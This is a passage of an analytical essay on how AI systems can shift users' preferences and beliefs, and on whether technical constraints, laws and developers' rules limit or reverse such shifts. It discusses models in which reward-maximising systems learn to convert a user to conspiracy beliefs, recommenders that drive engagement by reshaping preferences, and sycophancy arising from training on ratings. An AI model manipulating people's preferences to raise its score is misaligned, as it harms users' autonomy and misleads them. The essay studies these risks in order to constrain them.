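Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by varying what the system does instead of who has access to it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a study in which 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two differently programmed systems, then judged the dilemmas again alone two weeks later. A season or a news story would affect both groups equally, so it could not explain a difference between them. Such a comparison shows the effect of the programming, but not how far either group's judgments have moved from what they would have been without AI.

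Averages can hide drift even in a well-controlled trial. If an agreeable system moves supporters of the charge up by 5 points and an equal number of opponents down by 5, average support will not change. Researchers therefore need to record each person's initial view and measure whether they moved further in the direction they already leaned.

The voter can't compare her views with those she would have held without the system's influence. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest signs she could watch for, such as rephrasing a question until she gets the answer she wants, or becoming steadily more certain. They also suggest asking the system for the strongest counterargument. These habits take little effort, but they rely on her noticing a change that is by definition gradual.

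Trials also need to last long enough, or at least to keep following people after the conversations end. In the simple model, a shift that will level off at 5 points has reached 1.7 points after four weekly conversations, and one that will level off at 25 has reached 1.9. A trial would need more than 70,000 people in each group to tell them apart. If the conversations then stopped, the shifts would fall to about 0.6 and 1.6 points after ten weeks, and about 3,600 people in each group would be enough. Researchers could therefore learn more about the effects of years of use from a trial with a month of use and ten weeks of follow-up without it than from a much larger trial that ended on the last day of use.

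## Can a limit on preference change be written down for an AI system?

A trial can show that an AI system has changed what its users want, but only after the change has happened. A developer might prefer to set a limit in advance by including it in the system's training objective. To do that, the developer needs a mathematical description of a person whose preferences can change.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

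Developers often describe what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system might do. Training then adjusts the system's policy, its way of choosing what to do in each situation, to earn the highest total score. This normally assumes the scoring rule stays the same.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a person's preferences are fixed. In its model, a person's "cognitive state" includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change her state as well as the world, so they can change the reward function used to score them.

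Their simplest example has two states. Bob either has ordinary views or believes in conspiracy theories. In each round, the system can show him conspiracy content, after which he believes in conspiracies, or do nothing, after which he has ordinary views. Bob scores these actions differently in each state:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 10 | −100 |
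| Believes in conspiracies | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with ordinary views and the developer trains the system to maximise his total satisfaction score across all rounds. Doing nothing for ten rounds scores 100. Showing him conspiracy content scores −100 in the first round, but he likes it by the second, and the other nine rounds add 900. The total is 800, so training favours converting him, although nobody asked for that. Over only two rounds, converting him would score 0 and leaving him alone would score 20, so conversion gives a higher total only if there are at least three rounds.

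Planning over fewer rounds would therefore protect Bob, but it does not work in general. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases users at once but makes them lose trust in the system later. A system that plans only one round ahead would use clickbait that a system planning further ahead would avoid.

### Which version of Bob should decide?

The developer could instead judge all ten rounds by Bob's preferences at the start, or by those he has at the end.

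| Preferences used as the judge | Total for doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 |
| Current, round by round | 100 | 800 |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 |

Scoring every round by his final preferences gives the system the strongest incentive to change him, because his converted self also approves of the first round. The incentive exists even if there is only one round. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings resembles this objective, since a reply can change a person's preferences before they rate it. The comparison relies on simplifying assumptions, but it fits the sycophancy described earlier.

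Judging by initial preferences protects Bob only because he started with ordinary views. If he had already believed in conspiracies when the developer recorded his preferences, the same objective would favour giving him more conspiracy content, and converting him back if he later lost interest on his own. This standard can also require a change that the person comes to hate. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. A system that serves his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

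Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if every possible version of Bob, judging by the reward function he would then have, rates it at least as good as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the developer picks one that can't be made better for one version of Bob without becoming worse for another. The rule still allows influence that every version would welcome.

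In Bob's case, no such influence exists. Judged by his ordinary views, each round of conspiracy content scores 110 points less than doing nothing, so even a single round fails and only inaction passes. The same could happen whenever a person's possible selves disagree sharply, as Carroll and colleagues admit. Even an accurate summary of the congestion charge might fail if the voter could come to distrust statistics so much that she would rather have heard nothing.

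Their example of an AI personal trainer shows a drawback such caution can have. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, she does not want the system to nudge her to exercise. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges, including those she gets when she is tired. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the scores must treat the two alike. A rule that stops the system from influencing Bob also stops it from nudging Diana. Many people would want to protect Bob but nudge Diana, and they would need a reason from outside the mathematics, perhaps that exercise is good for her and the conspiracy theories are false.

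### A distance, a cap and a budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and try to limit how much. Their "bounded influence" condition compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with her expected preferences under a baseline policy. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

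where d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the gap never exceeds a cap, δ, and the gaps over the whole period add up to no more than a budget, B:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose the voter's support for the congestion charge would have stayed at 42 out of 100 without the system, and each weekly conversation with the system raises it by half a point. The cap is 3 points and the budget is 10.

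| Week | Support | Gap from baseline | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 45.0 | 3.0 | 10.5 |

Every week is within the cap, but the total exceeds the budget in the sixth week. The budget therefore catches a slow drift that a reviewer looking at any single week would have approved.

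The total is much larger than the voter's 3-point change because the formula counts the whole gap again each week. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she can be from the baseline at any time. It would therefore allow a sudden jump of 3 points in the first week. If the developer counted only the new change each week, the same budget would last 20 weeks.

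An advantage of counting the gap repeatedly is that a lasting change uses more of the budget than a brief one. A 3-point change that halves every week adds up to just under 6 points and passes, while a 2-point change that never fades reaches 12 points in the sixth week and fails. But the result then depends on how long the developer keeps counting, since even a lasting change of 0.2 points would exceed the budget within a year.

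The formula compares expected preferences, so it also misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out, just as the average result of a trial can. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would avoid this.

### Penalties tested on simulated users

A developer can lower the system's score for preference changes beyond some limit instead of forbidding them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on simulated users of a recommender, a system that chooses which items to show people. The researchers trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, to estimate their preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them.

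They then trained one recommender to maximise long-term engagement and another to do well on three equally weighted scores. The first was engagement. The second was the value the chosen items would have had to users with their initial preferences, and the third was the value they would have had to users whose preferences had developed under a recommender that picked items at random. The random recommender was a stand-in for "natural" change.

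| Score | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by "natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender drove users toward preferences that made their choices easier to predict. The second kept users' preferences closer to both reference points, but engagement was about 30% lower, a loss large enough to matter to a company. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the researchers had trained the second recommender to increase that sum. They had also designed the simulation to give recommenders an incentive to change users' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can work when that incentive exists, but not how often real recommenders have it.

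Those figures were calculated from the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody would have for real people. When the researchers used their trained model's estimates instead, the penalised recommender still ranked above the other, but some of the estimated values were badly wrong. For one engagement-only recommender, the estimated value by "natural" preferences was 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between two systems, but a cap or a budget also needs accurate values, because otherwise a system could pass when it should fail.

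### Who picks the baseline?

Inaction is a clear enough baseline for Bob, but it is harder to define for a chatbot that the voter has asked for information, because she might otherwise have read nothing or turned to another source. Suppose she ends at 45 after using the chatbot, but would have stayed at 42 with no information, fallen to 39 after reading a local paper that opposes the charge, or risen to 44 after a briefing from the council. The gaps are 3, 6 and 1 points, so with a cap of 3 the chatbot passes against the first and third baselines and fails against the second.

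Whoever picks the baseline therefore has considerable control over the result, and a company would have an interest in picking one that makes its system look good. It might compare each new version with the last. If each version moved users 3 points further than the one before, five versions could move them 15 points without any version breaking the cap.

If a system loses points whenever a person moves away from her initial preferences, it can gain points by pulling her back, even when she changed her mind for good reasons. Her initial preferences are therefore a less neutral baseline than they may seem. In the recommender study, Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that tries to keep preferences static.

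*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a similar danger mathematically, in a society where everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant pulls its user toward its estimate of her values, while experience pulls her toward values that suit her circumstances. Suppose her circumstances change so that she would do better to move by 20 points, and experience closes 10% of the remaining distance each week. If the assistant pulls her back just as strongly toward an estimate of her old values that it never updates, she gets stuck after 10 points. The paper's simulations, which involve no real users, suggest that assistants that adapt would reduce the risk of this kind of lock-in.

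Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so it might be minimal intervention in one case and a human tutor in another. They also say that a baseline without intervention is a poor standard for someone whose present course involves addiction or violence. This seems right, but it means someone has to judge which courses are good before anyone can calculate the distance. An outside body could at least set the baseline before the developer sees any results, and ask for results measured against a second baseline.

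### Measuring preferences without changing them

People's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Some pairs came up repeatedly over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were less consistent on harder choices. Some of these changes may have come from careful reconsideration, but some probably came from fatigue or inattention.

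Noise like this would make a cap for individuals almost useless. If each of the voter's ratings had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, two ratings of an unchanged opinion would differ by more than 3 points about two-thirds of the time. The developer also cannot observe what the voter would have thought under the baseline. It can estimate actual and baseline opinions more reliably for groups. With 5,000 people in each group and the assumptions used for the earlier trials, the gap between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.3 points.

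Asking about a preference can also help create it. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's answers depended on the wording and order of the questions, and on whether they had to choose between options or put a price on them. A voter who rates the congestion charge every week may form a firmer opinion of it than she otherwise would. To check for this, the developer could question some randomly chosen people only at the end and compare their answers with those of people it questioned weekly. It could instead infer preferences from behaviour, but it would then need an assumption about how people choose, because a man who clicks on an alarming headline may not want to see more like it.

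### Why a budget penalises good teaching

Suppose a statistics course moves a student's view of the charge by 12 points because she can now read the evidence, and a deceptive chatbot moves someone else's by 12 points with invented figures. Both changes use the same amount of the budget because the distance is the same.

Kanwal and Tran add other conditions that could separate the two cases. Under one, the system must not, on average, increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The deceptive chatbot would fail this condition. But a policy has to meet every condition, so accuracy does not give the course a larger budget. Comparing the course with a human tutor would help, but only if the course raises pupils' interest in mathematics no more than the tutor does. If interest reaches 60 out of 100 with a human tutor and 75 with an AI system, the 15-point gap has to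 be explained.

Another of their conditions is whether the person endorses what happened once it is over, but as noted earlier, an influence can produce its own approval. It seems better to treat a large distance as a reason to investigate than as proof of wrongdoing. Carroll and colleagues take this approach in their recommender study, where they propose flagging unusual changes for closer examination.

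### Limiting the cost of return directly

A cap on distance also does little to limit how hard a change is to reverse. Two systems might each move voters 3 points, from 42 to 45, one by giving them a wrong figure for shop takings and the other by convincing them that newspapers always lie about the charge. After a ten-minute correction, the first group might return to 42.5 and the second only to 44.5. In contrast, a student who asks a system to argue her into the opposite view before a debate might move 15 points and return to her original view by the next morning.

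Kanwal and Tran come closest to requiring that a person be able to return to her earlier preferences. Under their principle of "empowerment under uncertainty", a system that is unsure what someone wants should keep her options open, including her ability to change her beliefs and values. They give no formula or threshold. The condition also weakens as the system becomes more confident about her preferences, so it might offer little protection against a system that had made those preferences easy to predict.

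A developer could instead limit the return cost itself. It might define this as the number of minutes of accurate correction needed to bring a group's average to within 1 point of the baseline, and require

return cost ≤ K

with K set at, say, 15 minutes. To test a system, it would randomly assign persuaded people to corrections of different lengths and repeat the survey some weeks later, since the effect of a correction can fade. This would take far more work than calculating a distance, and it would still need a baseline. Predicting the return cost before release would be harder still, because a model would have to learn from people who had been persuaded and then corrected.

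It is not enough that a preference change can be reversed quickly if nobody reverses it. Bob's case is as reversible as the model allows, because one round of doing nothing restores his ordinary views. But a system that maximises his satisfaction never chooses that round, since by then he would score it at −100, and Bob would not ask for it either. The constraint therefore has to specify who starts the reversal, perhaps the company through the error notices suggested earlier, and it has to count the time users spend finding and opening the correction.

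The correction must also be accurate and address something the system got wrong. Otherwise a good statistics course would fail the test because its students did not give up what they had correctly learned. If the course contained a mistaken formula, students who understood the subject should be able to drop it quickly once someone showed them the error. Good teaching could then pass the test no matter how much it had changed the students, which a distance budget does not allow.

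A system could also achieve a low return cost by leaving people so unsure of themselves that anyone could change their minds. To detect this, the developer could adapt the earlier test, which used strong and weak arguments, by giving another group a false correction of the same length. If the false correction works as well as the accurate one, the system has made people easy to sway in any direction.

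## Do laws and AI developers' rules protect the ability to refuse and reverse?

No law limits how hard it may be to return to an earlier belief. But legislators have long given people a fixed period to back out of purchases, and in the European Union they now also prescribe the wording on the button for doing so.

### Changing one's mind about a purchase

Suppose a salesman visits a woman at home and persuades her to buy a $900 water filter. The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule lets her cancel without giving a reason until midnight on the third business day after the sale. The salesman must tell her this at the time of the sale and give her two copies of a cancellation form. If she mails one by the deadline, the seller has ten days to refund all her money. But the rule does not cover sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone, so it would not protect her if a chatbot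 had sold her the same filter.

European buyers have more time to withdraw, and they can also withdraw from online purchases. The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) usually gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from contracts made at a distance. The same period applies to purchases made away from a trader's premises, according to ECC-Net, a network of European consumer centres. If the influence of sales talk halved every four days, about 9% would remain after 14 days, far less than after three.

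Since 19 June 2026, online traders have also had to provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where the contract was made (ECC Finland, *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*). Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2023), a prominent button must read "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and it must stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer gives her name, identifies the contract and says where to send the confirmation. She then presses a second button to confirm, which is useful friction because it catches accidental withdrawals. The trader must send her a dated acknowledgement that she can keep.

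For financial services sold at a distance, the same directive gives people 14 days to withdraw, or 30 for a personal pension. It excludes shares, currencies and other products whose price may move during the period, because buyers could otherwise wait and withdraw only if the price fell. The period does not begin until the buyer has received the terms of the contract. If she never receives them, the right to withdraw normally ends after 12 months and 14 days, but that limit does not apply if the trader never told her that she could withdraw.

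The directive also covers pressure before a purchase. Its preamble says that traders should not deceive or "nudge" buyers of financial services through the design of an interface, for example by making one choice more prominent than another. This applies to designs that materially distort or impair people's ability to choose freely, "either on purpose or in effect". A bank may not use such a design even if it gives customers 14 days to withdraw.

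### Leaving a subscription

Cancelling a subscription is a weaker reversal than withdrawing from a contract because it stops future payments but usually doesn't refund past ones.

The main US federal law on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It requires sellers to disclose the important terms, obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging her, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) explains that the agency's own 1973 rule applies only to plans such as book-of-the-month clubs. FTC staff estimated that 25 sellers were subject to it.

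In October 2024 the FTC replaced the old rule with the "click to cancel" rule, as it is widely known, which covered all such subscriptions. Businesses had until 14 July 2025 to comply with parts of it. Six days before that deadline, a federal appeals court struck down the new rule because the FTC had skipped a preliminary regulatory analysis required by law. The judges wrote that they "certainly do not endorse" unfair and deceptive practices, but that the procedural faults were "fatal", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025). The ruling brought the 1973 rule back into force.

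The FTC began again in March 2026 by asking for public comments. Complaints about these subscriptions had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Some of the FTC's questions closely resemble those in a sludge audit. It asked how long people take to join and to cancel, including time spent waiting for a representative, and wanted figures for quicker and slower customers as well as the average. It also asked how often people try to cancel and fail, and whether it is unfair to offer a discount to someone who is trying to leave. According to Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), the FTC has announced neither a replacement rule nor a timetable, and about 30 states have rules of their own.

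New York City's "click to cancel" rule took effect on 1 October 2026. Cancelling must be as simple as joining, and people who joined in person must be able to cancel online. Mondaq's *NYC's "Click To Cancel" Rule Is Now In Effect* (2026) reports fines of up to $3,500 per violation. *Leaving New York, Never Easy, But Now A Little Easier* (2026), from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that a business that breaks the rule is also liable for what it charged a customer after their first attempt to cancel.

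This liability would make a difficult cancellation process much less profitable. In the invented audit of a $15-a-month service, 3,000 people gave up on cancelling and each paid for four more months. About 500 of them never found the cancellation page and might have trouble proving that they had tried to cancel. The other 2,500 together paid $150,000, which the company would have to return if it had broken the rule.

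These laws protect AI subscribers in the same way they protect gym members. The voter could cancel her subscription to the system that changed her mind about the congestion charge, and in Europe she might get a refund, but she would still support the charge.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to the influence itself. The 2021 draft, as Franklin and colleagues quote it, covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" materially distort behaviour in a way that caused physical or psychological harm. The final version, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is broader. It prohibits an AI practice that has all of these elements:

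1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes someone to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group.

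Suppose a campaign group builds an AI system that gives the voter invented figures for shop takings, and she votes for the charge because of them. The first three elements are probably present, since the system deceived her and a vote is a decision. The fourth is much harder to establish, because one vote for a congestion charge is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. A lawyer would have to argue about the voters as a group. If she had changed her opinion but not voted, even the third element would be doubtful.

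A distortion of behaviour can be "material" however briefly it lasts. A fraudster's chatbot that gets a man to transfer his savings within five minutes has materially distorted his behaviour, even if he sees through the trick an hour later. But the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list duration and reversibility among the factors that help decide whether the resulting harm is significant, along with severity, scale, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected. A loss that the victim can recover the following week therefore counts for less than a permanent one.

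On this reading, the harm has to be hard to reverse, not the belief. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is stressful. Its users might permanently lose their taste for cigarettes without noticing the technique. Bovens would presumably object to it, as he did to subliminal images on television.

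The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A system that argues plainly for the congestion charge with accurate figures would therefore be legal, no matter how long its effect lasted. That seems right, because a lasting effect is only weak evidence of manipulation. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and courts ultimately decide what Article 5 means.

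National authorities enforce the ban, and the Commission's AI Office has powers over some systems built on a developer's own general-purpose model. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcing the ban against a conversational system would still be difficult, because an authority would need private transcripts to prove deception. It would also have to show the deception's effect, which requires evidence of what people would otherwise have decided.

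The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses beliefs more directly. It helps developers of the most capable models show that they meet their duties under the Act. Developers who sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Under the code, a risk can also count as more serious if it is difficult or impossible to reverse. These provisions could cover a slanted chatbot with millions of users, but they don't entitle individual voters to demand anything for themselves.

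### Companion chatbots and a law still to come

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours in a long conversation that they are not talking to a human. California requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break.

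A reminder may help someone stop for the evening, but it does little about an attachment that has grown over a year. Neither law specifically addresses companion apps' guilt-inducing farewells. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interface design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

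### What developers ask of their own systems

AI developers' rules come closer to protecting beliefs. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should not steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes leaving out relevant facts or emphasising them selectively, so the rule would apply to the voter's one-sided summary even if every claim in it were true. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' real-world relationships, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

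Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains the most detailed rules on this subject. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It also asks for "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude", which would rule out the imagined conversation in which a system undermined the voter's confidence in reading statistics and then offered to interpret everything for her.

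The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This exception is sensible because someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson. But an influence can lead a person to approve of it, so the standard works better for a single request than for a year-long relationship.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead addresses what a model could do if someone misused it. The third version, from September 2025, introduced a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A model reaches the threshold only if additional harm on a severe scale is the likely result, and it then requires further safety measures. Because the definition covers change over the course of interactions, testing only single replies would not be enough. Yet a model could shift millions of people's opinions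 by a few points and stay below the threshold if no severe harm was likely to follow.

None of these documents gives a user a way to undo a change of mind, or requires the developer to tell her later that a model's claim was false. Their honesty rules may lead a model to correct itself if she returns to the subject, but a voter who has no doubts will not return to it.

Each developer also largely judges its own compliance. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some practices by law. A company can rewrite its own rules at any time, and a user misled by its system usually cannot sue it for breaking them.

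### Reversal for contracts, prevention for beliefs

| Rule | What it protects | Must refusing be easy? | Must reversal be possible? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cooling-Off Rule | Money and contract | Not addressed | Yes, for three business days | FTC |
| EU right of withdrawal | Money and contract | Partly, through limits on interface design for financial services | Yes, usually for 14 days | National authorities and courts |
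| US subscription rules | Money | Yes, the seller needs express consent | Future charges only, with some repayment in New York City | FTC, states and cities |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Decisions | Indirectly, by banning some techniques | No, but reversibility affects how serious a harm is | National authorities and the AI Office |
| Companion chatbot laws | Safety, and knowing that it is AI | Reminders only | No | The attorney general in New York, users' lawsuits in California |
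| OpenAI's Model Spec | Decisions and beliefs | Indirectly, by discouraging steering | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's constitution | Decisions and beliefs | Indirectly, by limiting the means of influence | No | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Beliefs and behaviour, where severe harm is likely | No | No | Google DeepMind |

The table mostly supports the hypothesis that the law guarantees reversal for contracts but never for beliefs. Even for contracts, the guarantee depends on where and how someone made the purchase. For beliefs, legislators and developers rely on preventing bad influence and offer the person little help if prevention fails.

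At least one case is a partial exception. For decades the American company Warner-Lambert advertised its mouthwash Listerine as a remedy for colds. In 1975 the FTC ordered it to state in future advertisements that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats or make them less severe. The order applied to about $10 million of advertising, and a federal appeals court largely upheld it in 1977. The legal reason for requiring a correction, and not just an end to the old advertisements, was that the false belief they had created would outlast them.

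### Could anyone enforce a right to reverse a belief?

A court can order a seller to refund $900 and check that the money has arrived, but it cannot order that the voter's support for the congestion charge be restored to 42 out of 100, and trying to would violate her freedom of thought. A right to reverse a belief could therefore be enforced only through duties on the company, such as the duty to publish a correction in the Listerine case.

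One such duty would be to give the voter a dated record of the conversation to keep, as traders must when someone withdraws from a contract. This would help with a concern that Franklin and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence violates autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. With the record, she could at least find out where her view of the shops came from, or show the conversation to someone who knows more about traffic.

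A second duty would be to notify the voter when the company learns that its system told her something false. A right to withdraw helps only people who know they want to get out, and someone whose belief has been changed usually doesn't know this. The European rules on financial services could offer a model, because the 14-day withdrawal period does not start until the customer has received the terms. Any time limit on the voter's right to a correction could likewise start only when she has received the notice.

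Suppose the false figure for shop takings appeared in 50,000 conversations. A regulator could check that the company had sent 50,000 notices, each with the right figure and a source. But if only 20% of people opened the notice, 40,000 would go on believing the false figure. The regulator could also ask for a randomised test of the notice and require the company to rewrite it if belief in the false figure hardly fell. That would make the company responsible for a correction that works on average, without making anyone responsible for what a particular voter thinks.

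The strongest objection to such a right concerns who decides what needs correcting. The claim that a mouthwash prevents colds is fairly easy to test, but many claims about a congestion charge are contested. The council that wants the charge should not be writing corrections to voters' conversations about it. Limiting the duty to specific factual errors and allowing appeals to a court would reduce this danger, but would not address the slant created by 40 true claims on one side. A company could counter that slant by offering the best case for the other side on request, but making this compulsory would give officials a say in what counts as the other side.

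The law is better at undoing what a false belief led someone to do than at undoing the belief itself. If a seller's false statement persuades a woman to sign a contract, contract law often lets her cancel it, even after any cooling-off period has ended. This works because the court can return both sides roughly to where they started, whatever she now believes about the product. A voter misled by a false statement has no similar remedy, because her ballot is secret and nobody can take it out of the count.
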